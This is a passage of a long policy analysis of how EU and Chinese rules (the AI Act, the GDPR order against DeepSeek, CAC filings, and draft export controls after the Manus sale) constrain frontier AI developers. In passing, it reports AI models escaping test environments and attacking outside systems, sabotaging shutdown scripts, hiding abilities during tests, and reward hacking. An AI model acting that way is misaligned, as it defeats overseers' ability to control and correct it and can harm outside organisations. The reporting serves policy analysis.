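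Developers are not legally required to sign the code, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects non-signatories to meet the code's standards in some other way. His firm sells representation to foreign providers, so it gains if they take the rules seriously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese developer received or answered a request.

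If the Hangzhou company finds the Act's requirements too expensive, it can avoid them by staying out of Europe. If it sells there without complying, the Commission can ask it to withdraw the model and then fine it, but may be unable to collect the fine if the company has no assets in Europe. Even if the Commission ended all the company's European sales, the company would still have its chips, staff, model and Chinese customers.

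Losing the European market might shrink a developer's next training budget. If Europe supplied 5 percent of its revenue and compute spending fell in proportion, the developer would train with 5 percent less compute. By Alexander's rule of thumb for converting compute into time, that would set it back by 8 to 16 days. A developer that earned half its revenue in Europe would lose three and a half to seven months, so the Act has much more influence over companies that do a large share of their business there.

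Excluding Chinese models would have drawbacks for Europe too. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and that Washington's brief withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June made European companies warier of relying on American suppliers. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies are themselves testing Chinese open-weight models.

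### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy has already tried to restrict a Chinese developer using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot for information, including what data they used to train it, and gave them 20 days to reply (Garante, 2025).

According to Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies declared in a reply that arrived on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this "entirely unsatisfactory" and that same day ordered an immediate block on their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

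By then DeepSeek's app was unavailable in Italian app stores, but Italians could still use the web version, according to datenschutz-notizen. The Garante relied on that use to establish that the GDPR applied. It also found breaches, including a privacy policy published only in English.

The order gave the Garante a legal basis for acting against the chatbot in Italy, but it did not cover the training of new models in China or the weights DeepSeek had already published. DeepSeek later released V4, and Huxiu describes a company that cut its running costs by about 95 percent when it switched to V4 from Anthropic's Claude. Nobody knows exactly what DeepSeek would have done without the order, but any effect on its research was too small to see from outside. The companies responded by denying that they were in the Italian market, which suggests that they cared little about keeping their users there.

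### When companies adopt EU rules worldwide

A rule that applies in one market can still change what a company does elsewhere if making one product for all markets is cheaper than making two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move away, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions.

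AI models only partly meet the last condition. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about training data might change the model that everyone uses. But a company can easily add a notice just for European users. The invented figures below, in millions of euros, are for a company that would lose €100 million in profit by leaving the EU.

| What the rule requires | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of a separate EU version | Cheapest choice |
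|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some data before training | 40 | 300 | Comply everywhere |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | 5 | 1 | Comply only in the EU |
| Buying licences for all training data | 400 | 600 | Leave the EU |

Only the first rule changes the product outside Europe. The third is the most demanding but has no effect abroad, because the company would give up its European profit rather than comply. A company can also delay its European launch. A three-month delay would cost this company €25 million and would not slow its releases elsewhere.

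Safety testing is more likely to affect models outside Europe. A company that tests a model for the Commission is testing the same weights it sells in America or Asia, and if it finds a serious fault, it may well fix the model for everyone. But it could also install a filter only for Europeans, or release the model elsewhere before the European tests are finished.

American companies' signatures on the code are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Several of them had published safety policies before the code existed, and California's SB 53 now requires similar disclosures, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing is due to EU rules. Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Such a slowdown would mainly hurt European users.

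In 2024 Meta said it would keep its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. It then wrote a licence that denied rights over those models to people and companies based in the EU, while developers elsewhere could download them. The case shows how easily a developer can separate Europe from the rest of the world, but it does not measure the Act's own effect, because the dispute was largely about privacy law and came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Nobody appears to have documented a Chinese developer changing how it trains models to satisfy the Act.

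Foreign governments can also push back. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion under a law other than the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission may hesitate to fine an American AI company if doing so would lead to tariffs on European exports.

### Escaped agents and the research exclusion

The Commission's first major dispute under the new powers concerns American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies do business in the EU, so the Commission could collect a fine, but the Act may not cover these incidents.

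In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of a Euronews report, Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. The Commission has given two different answers on whether the Act applies before a model is released. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that judging incidents case by case was not enough for legal certainty. In October an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

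Each side can find support in the Act's wording. The exclusion covers "any research, testing or development activity" before release. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial with a purpose, which hardly describes an accident. On the other hand, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could therefore accuse the companies of poor risk assessment without claiming that the escaped models were on sale. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report whose sources suggested this approach. However, Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, and OpenAI's escaped models were unreleased.

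Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

If the Commission's broader reading prevails, the Act will give companies with European customers a reason to contain their models during tests in California or Hangzhou. Under Scannell's reading, a developer could keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one without any duty under the Act. Chinese rules leave a similar gap for unreleased systems. Even the broader reading would do little about a Chinese laboratory with no European business. If one of its agents escaped and attacked a company in Berlin, the Commission might be entitled to fine the laboratory but would have no obvious way to collect the fine.

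## How tightly China controls its own AI developers

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes their tests, but no Chinese AI law requires a company to ask permission before it trains a frontier model or uses one internally. This matters because the argument against national AI rules depends on Chinese developers carrying on regardless. One reply, which is about half right, is that the Communist Party will keep frontier development under tight control whatever other countries do, so an American rule would not give China the lead.

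Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes China's "small-incision" approach to regulating AI, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or risk, based on older laws about cybersecurity, data and privacy. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs online censorship.

### The rules in order

The first rule dates from March 2022 and covers the algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content online. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file the type of algorithm, its uses and a self-assessment with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number and can withhold it if the papers are incomplete. Formally, this is a notification, since the service is already running when the provider files.

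The 2023 interim measures on generative AI go further. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls them the country's first regulation specific to the technology. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers to use lawful training data, uphold "core socialist values", and stop and report illegal output. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The authorities can suspend a provider that refuses to correct a breach. However, Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public is exempt.

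In practice, the security assessment works as an approval procedure. The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which tests the model and sends the file to the CAC. The tests come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 document by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which later turned it into a national standard. In the 2024 version, staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and 90 percent of the answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

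The questions cover 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power, and others involve discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. None involves a model escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon, so a model could pass easily and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Amodei.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that users can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. They submit their labelling arrangements with the filing, and app stores check them before listing an app. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that these rules drove an increase in enforcement this year. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both owned by TikTok's parent company,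 ByteDance.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found no new binding duties for developers (*AI Safety in China #23*). The amendment also raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

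The official document that deals most directly with frontier risks, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC, after its rules on generative AI, did not rush to issue more binding law and worked through TC260 instead. In the framework, published in September, the committee writes that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape their control. The committee cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, and broke out of test environments into real systems.

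One chapter of the framework gives safety guidelines for developing models, so TC260's advice covers training even though the 2023 measures do not. But companies file nothing under the framework, and officials cannot refuse a model because of it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Some of those standards may concern agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards report that proposes eight agent standards, six of them for the next year or two.

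The binding rules of 2026 mostly concern products. Zhao (2026) lists three developments in July in *China's new AI rules*, covering ethics, agents and AI that imitates people. The rules on human-like services ban AI partners for minors, and Concordia AI found the final version more lenient on industry than the draft but stricter about children. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) adds that a companion service must pass a CAC security assessment once it reaches certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

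Courts can impose liability after harm occurs. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which covers deepfakes, price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars (Yicai Global, *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication*, 2026). A person harmed by generative software must show that the provider was at fault, while a stricter standard applies to robots (Yablonskaya, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, 2026). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care the more autonomous their system is. A company attacked by another developer's escaped agent would presumably have to prove that the developer was careless.

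China has promised a general AI law but has not passed one. Observers once expected it in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm's review. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the government would speed up comprehensive legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Such standards could cover training. The official gave no date, and the drafts in circulation come from academics, including a group at Zhejiang University.

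### From training to public release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a frontier model, uses it for its own research, and then turns it into a chatbot.

| Stage | What AI rules require | How the state can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No licence or notice; ethics review for some sensitive projects | Pressure outside AI law, for example over chips |
| Use by the company's own researchers | Nothing under the 2023 measures | The same pressure |
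| Application to launch a public chatbot | Security assessment with the provincial office and the CAC | Refuse or delay approval |
| Listing in app stores | Proof of filing and labelling | Stores reject the app |
| Public service | Labels, removal and reporting of illegal output | Order changes, suspend the service, fine or prosecute |

The ethics review in the first row comes from a rule on scientific research in force since December 2023. Institutions that do sensitive AI research must set up their own ethics committee, which conducts the first review. Outside experts must then re-examine a few kinds of project, such as highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety. The rule has no compute or capability threshold that would automatically subject a large training run to review.

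The state has much more power over a company that wants to offer its model to the public. Chambers warns that the CAC may take down services that have not completed their filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content, and reports that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, was criminally prosecuted over the app's pornographic output. But a company refused at this stage would still have its trained model and could use it to build the next one.

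Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the interim measures took effect. In the meantime it announced an improved model, Ernie 3.5. Baidu lost users and revenue because of the delay, but the delay did not stop it from developing the next model.

A company can also publish a model's weights instead of running a chatbot. The 2023 measures do not mention open-weight models, although a business that builds a public service on one must go through the procedure. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight systems. Once people abroad have downloaded the weights, the CAC cannot remove their copies.

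### Control outside AI law

Chinese officials can influence training without using AI rules, most clearly through chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The training failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips and postponed the release. In September the newspaper reported that the CAC, China's internet regulator, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are correct, Beijing has already slowed a leading laboratory, though its aim was to reduce dependence on American hardware rather than to make AI safer.

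Limits on travel give the state some hold over researchers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them. Such limits keep knowledge in China and remind researchers of the state's authority, but they do not restrict what anyone builds at home. Beijing has also acted to keep AI companies and technology, such as the start-up Manus, from leaving.

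The party's presence inside companies is harder to assess. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any enterprise with three or more party members. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary held licences for news and video, so the state's obvious interest was in content. Outsiders do not know whether such a director has ever intervened in a decision about training AI models.

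State funding gives the government more influence over some developers than others. Caixin reports that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, a little over $8 billion, has made its first investments. A start-up that depends on the fund or on subsidised computing has reason to follow official priorities. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund, but the state still influenced its choice of chips.

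### Whether Beijing restrains, could halt or drives development

This evidence may mean that the state controls content and deployment but leaves training unrestricted. The exemption in the 2023 measures and a test built around political content support this reading, as does the fact that Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones despite stricter content rules.

Politics has some influence on training. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain companies and scientists. Developers must also filter forbidden material out of training data before they can apply for approval. But these constraints affect what a model will talk about much more than its capabilities, and a company can meet them with filters and extra training late in development.

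A second possibility is that Beijing leaves developers alone for now but would quickly halt frontier work if it saw a threat to its rule. It has moved fast against private companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed much of the industry within months. During the university entrance exams of June 2025, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies switched off chatbot features that students might have used to cheat.

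In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry's job includes protecting the party's rule, so it has a stronger reason than a regulator of consumer apps to act against an AI that threatens that rule.

But there is no public case of Beijing stopping a training run on safety grounds, and its earlier interventions concerned things officials could easily see, such as a scheduled share sale or a chatbot insulting the leadership. A model that hides its abilities during tests may give officials no warning, and they would have to recognise the threat before the developer published the weights. Beijing might also tolerate a danger it would otherwise stop if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.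 The state probably has the power to halt frontier work, but we can only guess whether it would use it.

The remaining reading is that the state itself is driving the race. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said he wanted AI to advance both quickly and steadily, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site. He said his agency would support research on agents and on the training and reasoning of large models, while also speeding up the AI law. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a Hong Kong report, adds that China's computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. Institutions that Jiang cited expected 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks under the current five-year plan, or roughly $110 billion a year.

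Even TC260's safety framework makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China. MoFo Tech finds that regulators in effect expect public AI services in China to be "local-first". This shields Chinese developers from American competition in a large home market, so the approval rules that delay them also help pay for their research.

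The state's spending is weaker evidence of a race to build the most capable model. Computing networks also serve factories, hospitals and ordinary chatbots, and the 4 trillion yuan is a forecast of investment, not a government budget. Jiang also warned local governments against rushing in all at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found earlier that Beijing cared most about spreading AI through the economy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), to which Loke also contributed, describes an industry adapting to a shortage of computing power. Despite this shortage, the state is not known to have tried to concentrate its chips in one or two laboratories.

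These readings can all be partly true, because a government can finance an industry, censor its products and keep the power to shut it down. Beijing's present rules would not slow a Chinese laboratory that was using its strongest model to build a stronger one. If the United States slowed its own laboratories, a matching Chinese delay would therefore depend on Beijing changing its policy or on Chinese companies choosing to be cautious.

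### What Chinese laboratories do about dangerous models

Chinese laboratories have published more about safety in the past two years, though unevenly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and tested leading models from several countries for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines". When DeepSeek described R1 in *Nature* that September, it included safety tests and rated the safety of the model itself as moderate. The service was much safer with an added system that screens requests and answers. DeepSeek had released R1's weights eight months earlier, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without that system.

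Later results are more worrying. *AI Safety in China* has covered Concordia AI's regular tests of American and Chinese frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings suggest that commercial caution has not kept up with the models' abilities, but they describe frontier models in general, so they do not establish that Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones.

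Some developers have responded with safety measures. Concordia AI's autumn newsletters cover a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by cheating at its task. Zhipu released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people have access, which is especially useful if it plans to publish the weights later. These measures are voluntary, and competition could lead the companies to drop them.

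Outside testing is also mostly voluntary. Ding's *ChinAI #351* translates an invitation to companies to register for safety tests in 2026 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Companies that expect their models to do badly can decline to take part. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

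That ranking dates from before the incidents of summer 2026, and TC260's new framework treats loss of control more seriously. But Chinese officials still seem more confident than many American researchers. They largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That confidence gives them less reason to slow AI development because of the risk.

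### What might change Beijing's view

Chinese AI developers would slow down only if Beijing or the companies themselves judged it to be in their own interest. A foreign country could still influence that judgement through its rules or its researchers' discoveries, and the evidence is stronger for discoveries.

The dangerous behaviour described in TC260's framework closely resembles American findings. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script to keep working. The framework's example of a model that broke into outside systems to improve its test score matches an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, two months before TC260 published. The passage names no company and cites only "industry reports", but the committee had very likely read about American models.

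An American law that made laboratories test their models and publish the failures could influence China by giving cautious Chinese officials more evidence to use at home. The best examples so far come from a nonprofit's research and a company's disclosure, so they show that findings can spread between countries, but not that a legal requirement produced them. Confidential reports to a regulator would not have the same effect.

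Chinese authorities have also responded to foreign products. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of weaknesses in OpenClaw, an Austrian programmer's open-source AI agent that was becoming popular in China. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's lobster mascot, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie discussed Beijing's reaction to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*

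These events may have sped up work already under way. TC260 had listed agent safety among its 2026 priorities, and *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, notes that policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks before the warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in September. The attention did not make officials more willing to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering in the same month that TC260 warned of self-improving AI.

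There is less evidence that foreign rules influence Chinese ones. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act. China's labelling rules took effect 11 months before the EU's transparency duties. Chinese drafters may have studied European proposals, but they did not wait for other countries to act. This supports the prediction that Beijing will control the AI output the Chinese public sees, whatever other countries do, but it gives little reason to expect Beijing to control frontier research regardless of what they do.

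TC260's framework lists export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" by "individual countries" among the risks to AI safety, because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

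## Manus and China's draft limits on exporting AI technology

Two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI technology a month after TC260 listed foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Beijing had already made Meta give up Manus, an AI company that began in China and had moved to Singapore. Both measures concern what leaves China, and neither limits what developers may train there.

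### The sale of Manus

Manus is an agent that carries out long tasks for users and drew wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its head office and core staff to Singapore, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Less than two weeks after the deal became public, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. In April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus said that its arrangement with Meta was over and that it was independent again.

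The order came from the Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Working Mechanism, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* by the advisory firm China Policy. The office is part of the NDRC and works under measures in force since January 2021. These measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including the purchase of a Chinese business's shares or assets, if the buyer would gain control of important information technology or another sensitive field. If the office prohibits a completed purchase, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the purchase. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so neither company could appeal to a Chinese court.

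This power depends on what the foreign buyer acquires in China, so it still applies when the company's head office is in Singapore. 荣 describes Manus as technology from China that its owners put into a Singaporean "shell company" and sold to an American giant. The Fudan Development Institute, part of a Shanghai university, called this "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origin. On that view, Meta was buying a Chinese business through a foreign holding company. The opposite view is that a company with its head office and core staff in Singapore has become Singaporean, whatever its history.

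Beijing could not enforce the order in Singapore by itself, but both companies had something to lose in China. Chinese advertisers supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024, even though the government blocks Facebook, and Manus's founders are Chinese. Either fact could have made the companies reluctant to defy the order, though some other pressure may have been decisive.

The case is a clear example of one state's law reversing a deal between two companies based abroad. Its effect on American AI development was probably small. Meta lost a product and a team, but it could still build its own agents, and if its engineers studied Manus's methods before August, they would still know what they had learned. The larger effect may be on Chinese founders. Those who watched the case would conclude that a company cannot succeed in China first and leave afterwards. That might persuade some to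 stay and others to go abroad before they write any code.

The State Council has since tightened control over the earlier step, the move abroad, through rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. 荣 writes that these rules govern the "bodies and equity" of Chinese AI companies, while the export list proposed in October identifies the technology that counts as a core national asset. A foreign investment review normally begins when a foreign buyer appears, and by then Manus had been in Singapore for months. The outbound investment rules let officials step in sooner.

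### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) issued Announcement No. 48 with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026. The announcement combines a draft list, which is not in force, with a registration duty, which is. The headline of an Associated Press report by Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, suggests that the controls are already in place, which is true only of the registration duty.

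The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministry proposed to prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, and took comments until 15 November.

In its translation of the 2025 version, CSET describes the catalogue as one of China's three main lists of controlled exports, along with two for dual-use goods and technology. The ministries have revised it several times since 2001 and have used it in a dispute with Washington before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the most valuable part of the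 app.

The registration duty began on the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must register the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October also count. A company has to register when:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
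- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- the ministry specifically tells it to.

The third case resembles Meta's purchase of Manus. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), trade lawyer Ting Peng warned that the duty could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. This fits a trend that 刘, 蒋 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun described in April. Their *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026) said that regulators were looking beyond changes of ownership to whether core AI technology was in substance leaving the country.

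Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register, and registration is not a licence. The first public example suggests that registering can be quick. According to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型* (2026), the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, a week after the announcement, that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, including some not yet out.

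No final list seems to have appeared by early December. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministries published the draft of the previous revision on 2 January 2025, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* recounts, and adopted it in July. At roughly the same speed, the new list would take effect in the spring of 2027.

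### Which models would need a licence

Under the draft, the core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The wording of the last test comes from *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item reading of the annex by Token Runner, a small site. Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service would also need a licence. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the category in China's Data Security Law for information related to national security and the lifelines of the economy.

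The ministry named no models, so outsiders have to interpret which ones meet these tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and in August ranked in the top three on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). It therefore meets two of the tests. According to 荣, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, which would be enough.

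The compute test would probably cover few models that the size test did not. At the rate assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, ten thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. By the method used earlier to estimate the training compute of DeepSeek's V3, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would reach 10^26 only after training on about 330 trillion tokens, some 22 times V3's total. If officials count all of a model's parameters, as 荣 and Chan do, this model would need a licence under the size test regardless of how much training it had received.

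The ranking test works more like a delay on exports. A model in ninth place in March might be fifteenth by August, and if it was also under both fixed limits, its developer could then export it without a licence. The developer would have to know which rankings the ministry considers mainstream, since a model can be seventh on one and twelfth on another.

The tests for agents are more detailed. According to 荣, an agent framework would need a licence if it could meet a set standard of accuracy when breaking a task into 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 or more agents at once, or choosing among 200 or more outside tools. Products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might be covered. It is unclear whether Manus would have been covered when it left for Singapore, because the early descriptions of it do not use these measures.

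The list also covers chip designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer, a threshold that is fairly easy to meet, and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Huawei could still sell a finished chip abroad, but would need a licence to sell the chip's design. A Chinese company would also need a licence to supply a foreign government with a complete computing centre above that size.

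### What could still leave China

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This covers the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Among 荣's examples, only ERNIE 5.0 stays fully subject to the controls, because Baidu has kept it closed.

Baidu could still sell access to it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that using a restricted model to serve customers abroad, through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), was outside the controls on exporting large models. The controls apply when the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. For a bank in Jakarta that wanted to use a restricted Chinese model, the draft would work roughly as follows:

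| How the bank gets the model | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or API | No export licence |
| By downloading weights published before the controls took effect | No export licence |
| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | An automatic licence before publication |
| From the developer's own cloud outside China | Possibly an automatic licence |
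| On the bank's own servers, under a private contract | An ordinary licence |

An automatic licence is meant to be a formality, which the ministry describes roughly as "report it and it can go". The spokesperson said it would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, having chips made abroad, and work on international standards. Chinese chip designers need foreign manufacturers because American controls limit what factories in China can make. The ministry promised further help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July.

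In July the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about a stricter measure, limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to a *Financial Times* report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The talks also covered overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft leaves both downloads and access largely open. The companies may have talked the ministry out of stricter limits, or Beijing may value the influence that free models bring. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use.

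Because so much is left open, the list would mainly keep unpublished technology in China: the weights of closed models, the source code of agents, chip designs and the methods for running large clusters. It would also make it harder for a foreign company to buy the firms that own this technology. It would do much less to keep knowledge in the country. An engineer who takes a job in California brings much of her laboratory's method with her, and a change of job does not require registration. To limit that loss, Beijing relies on measures such as its reported limits on travel.

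None of these rules limits training. The draft's threshold applies only when the technology goes abroad, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, without registering anything under Announcement No. 48. Beijing could use the same threshold to require developers to report large training runs, but it has not proposed doing so.

### Why Beijing wants the list
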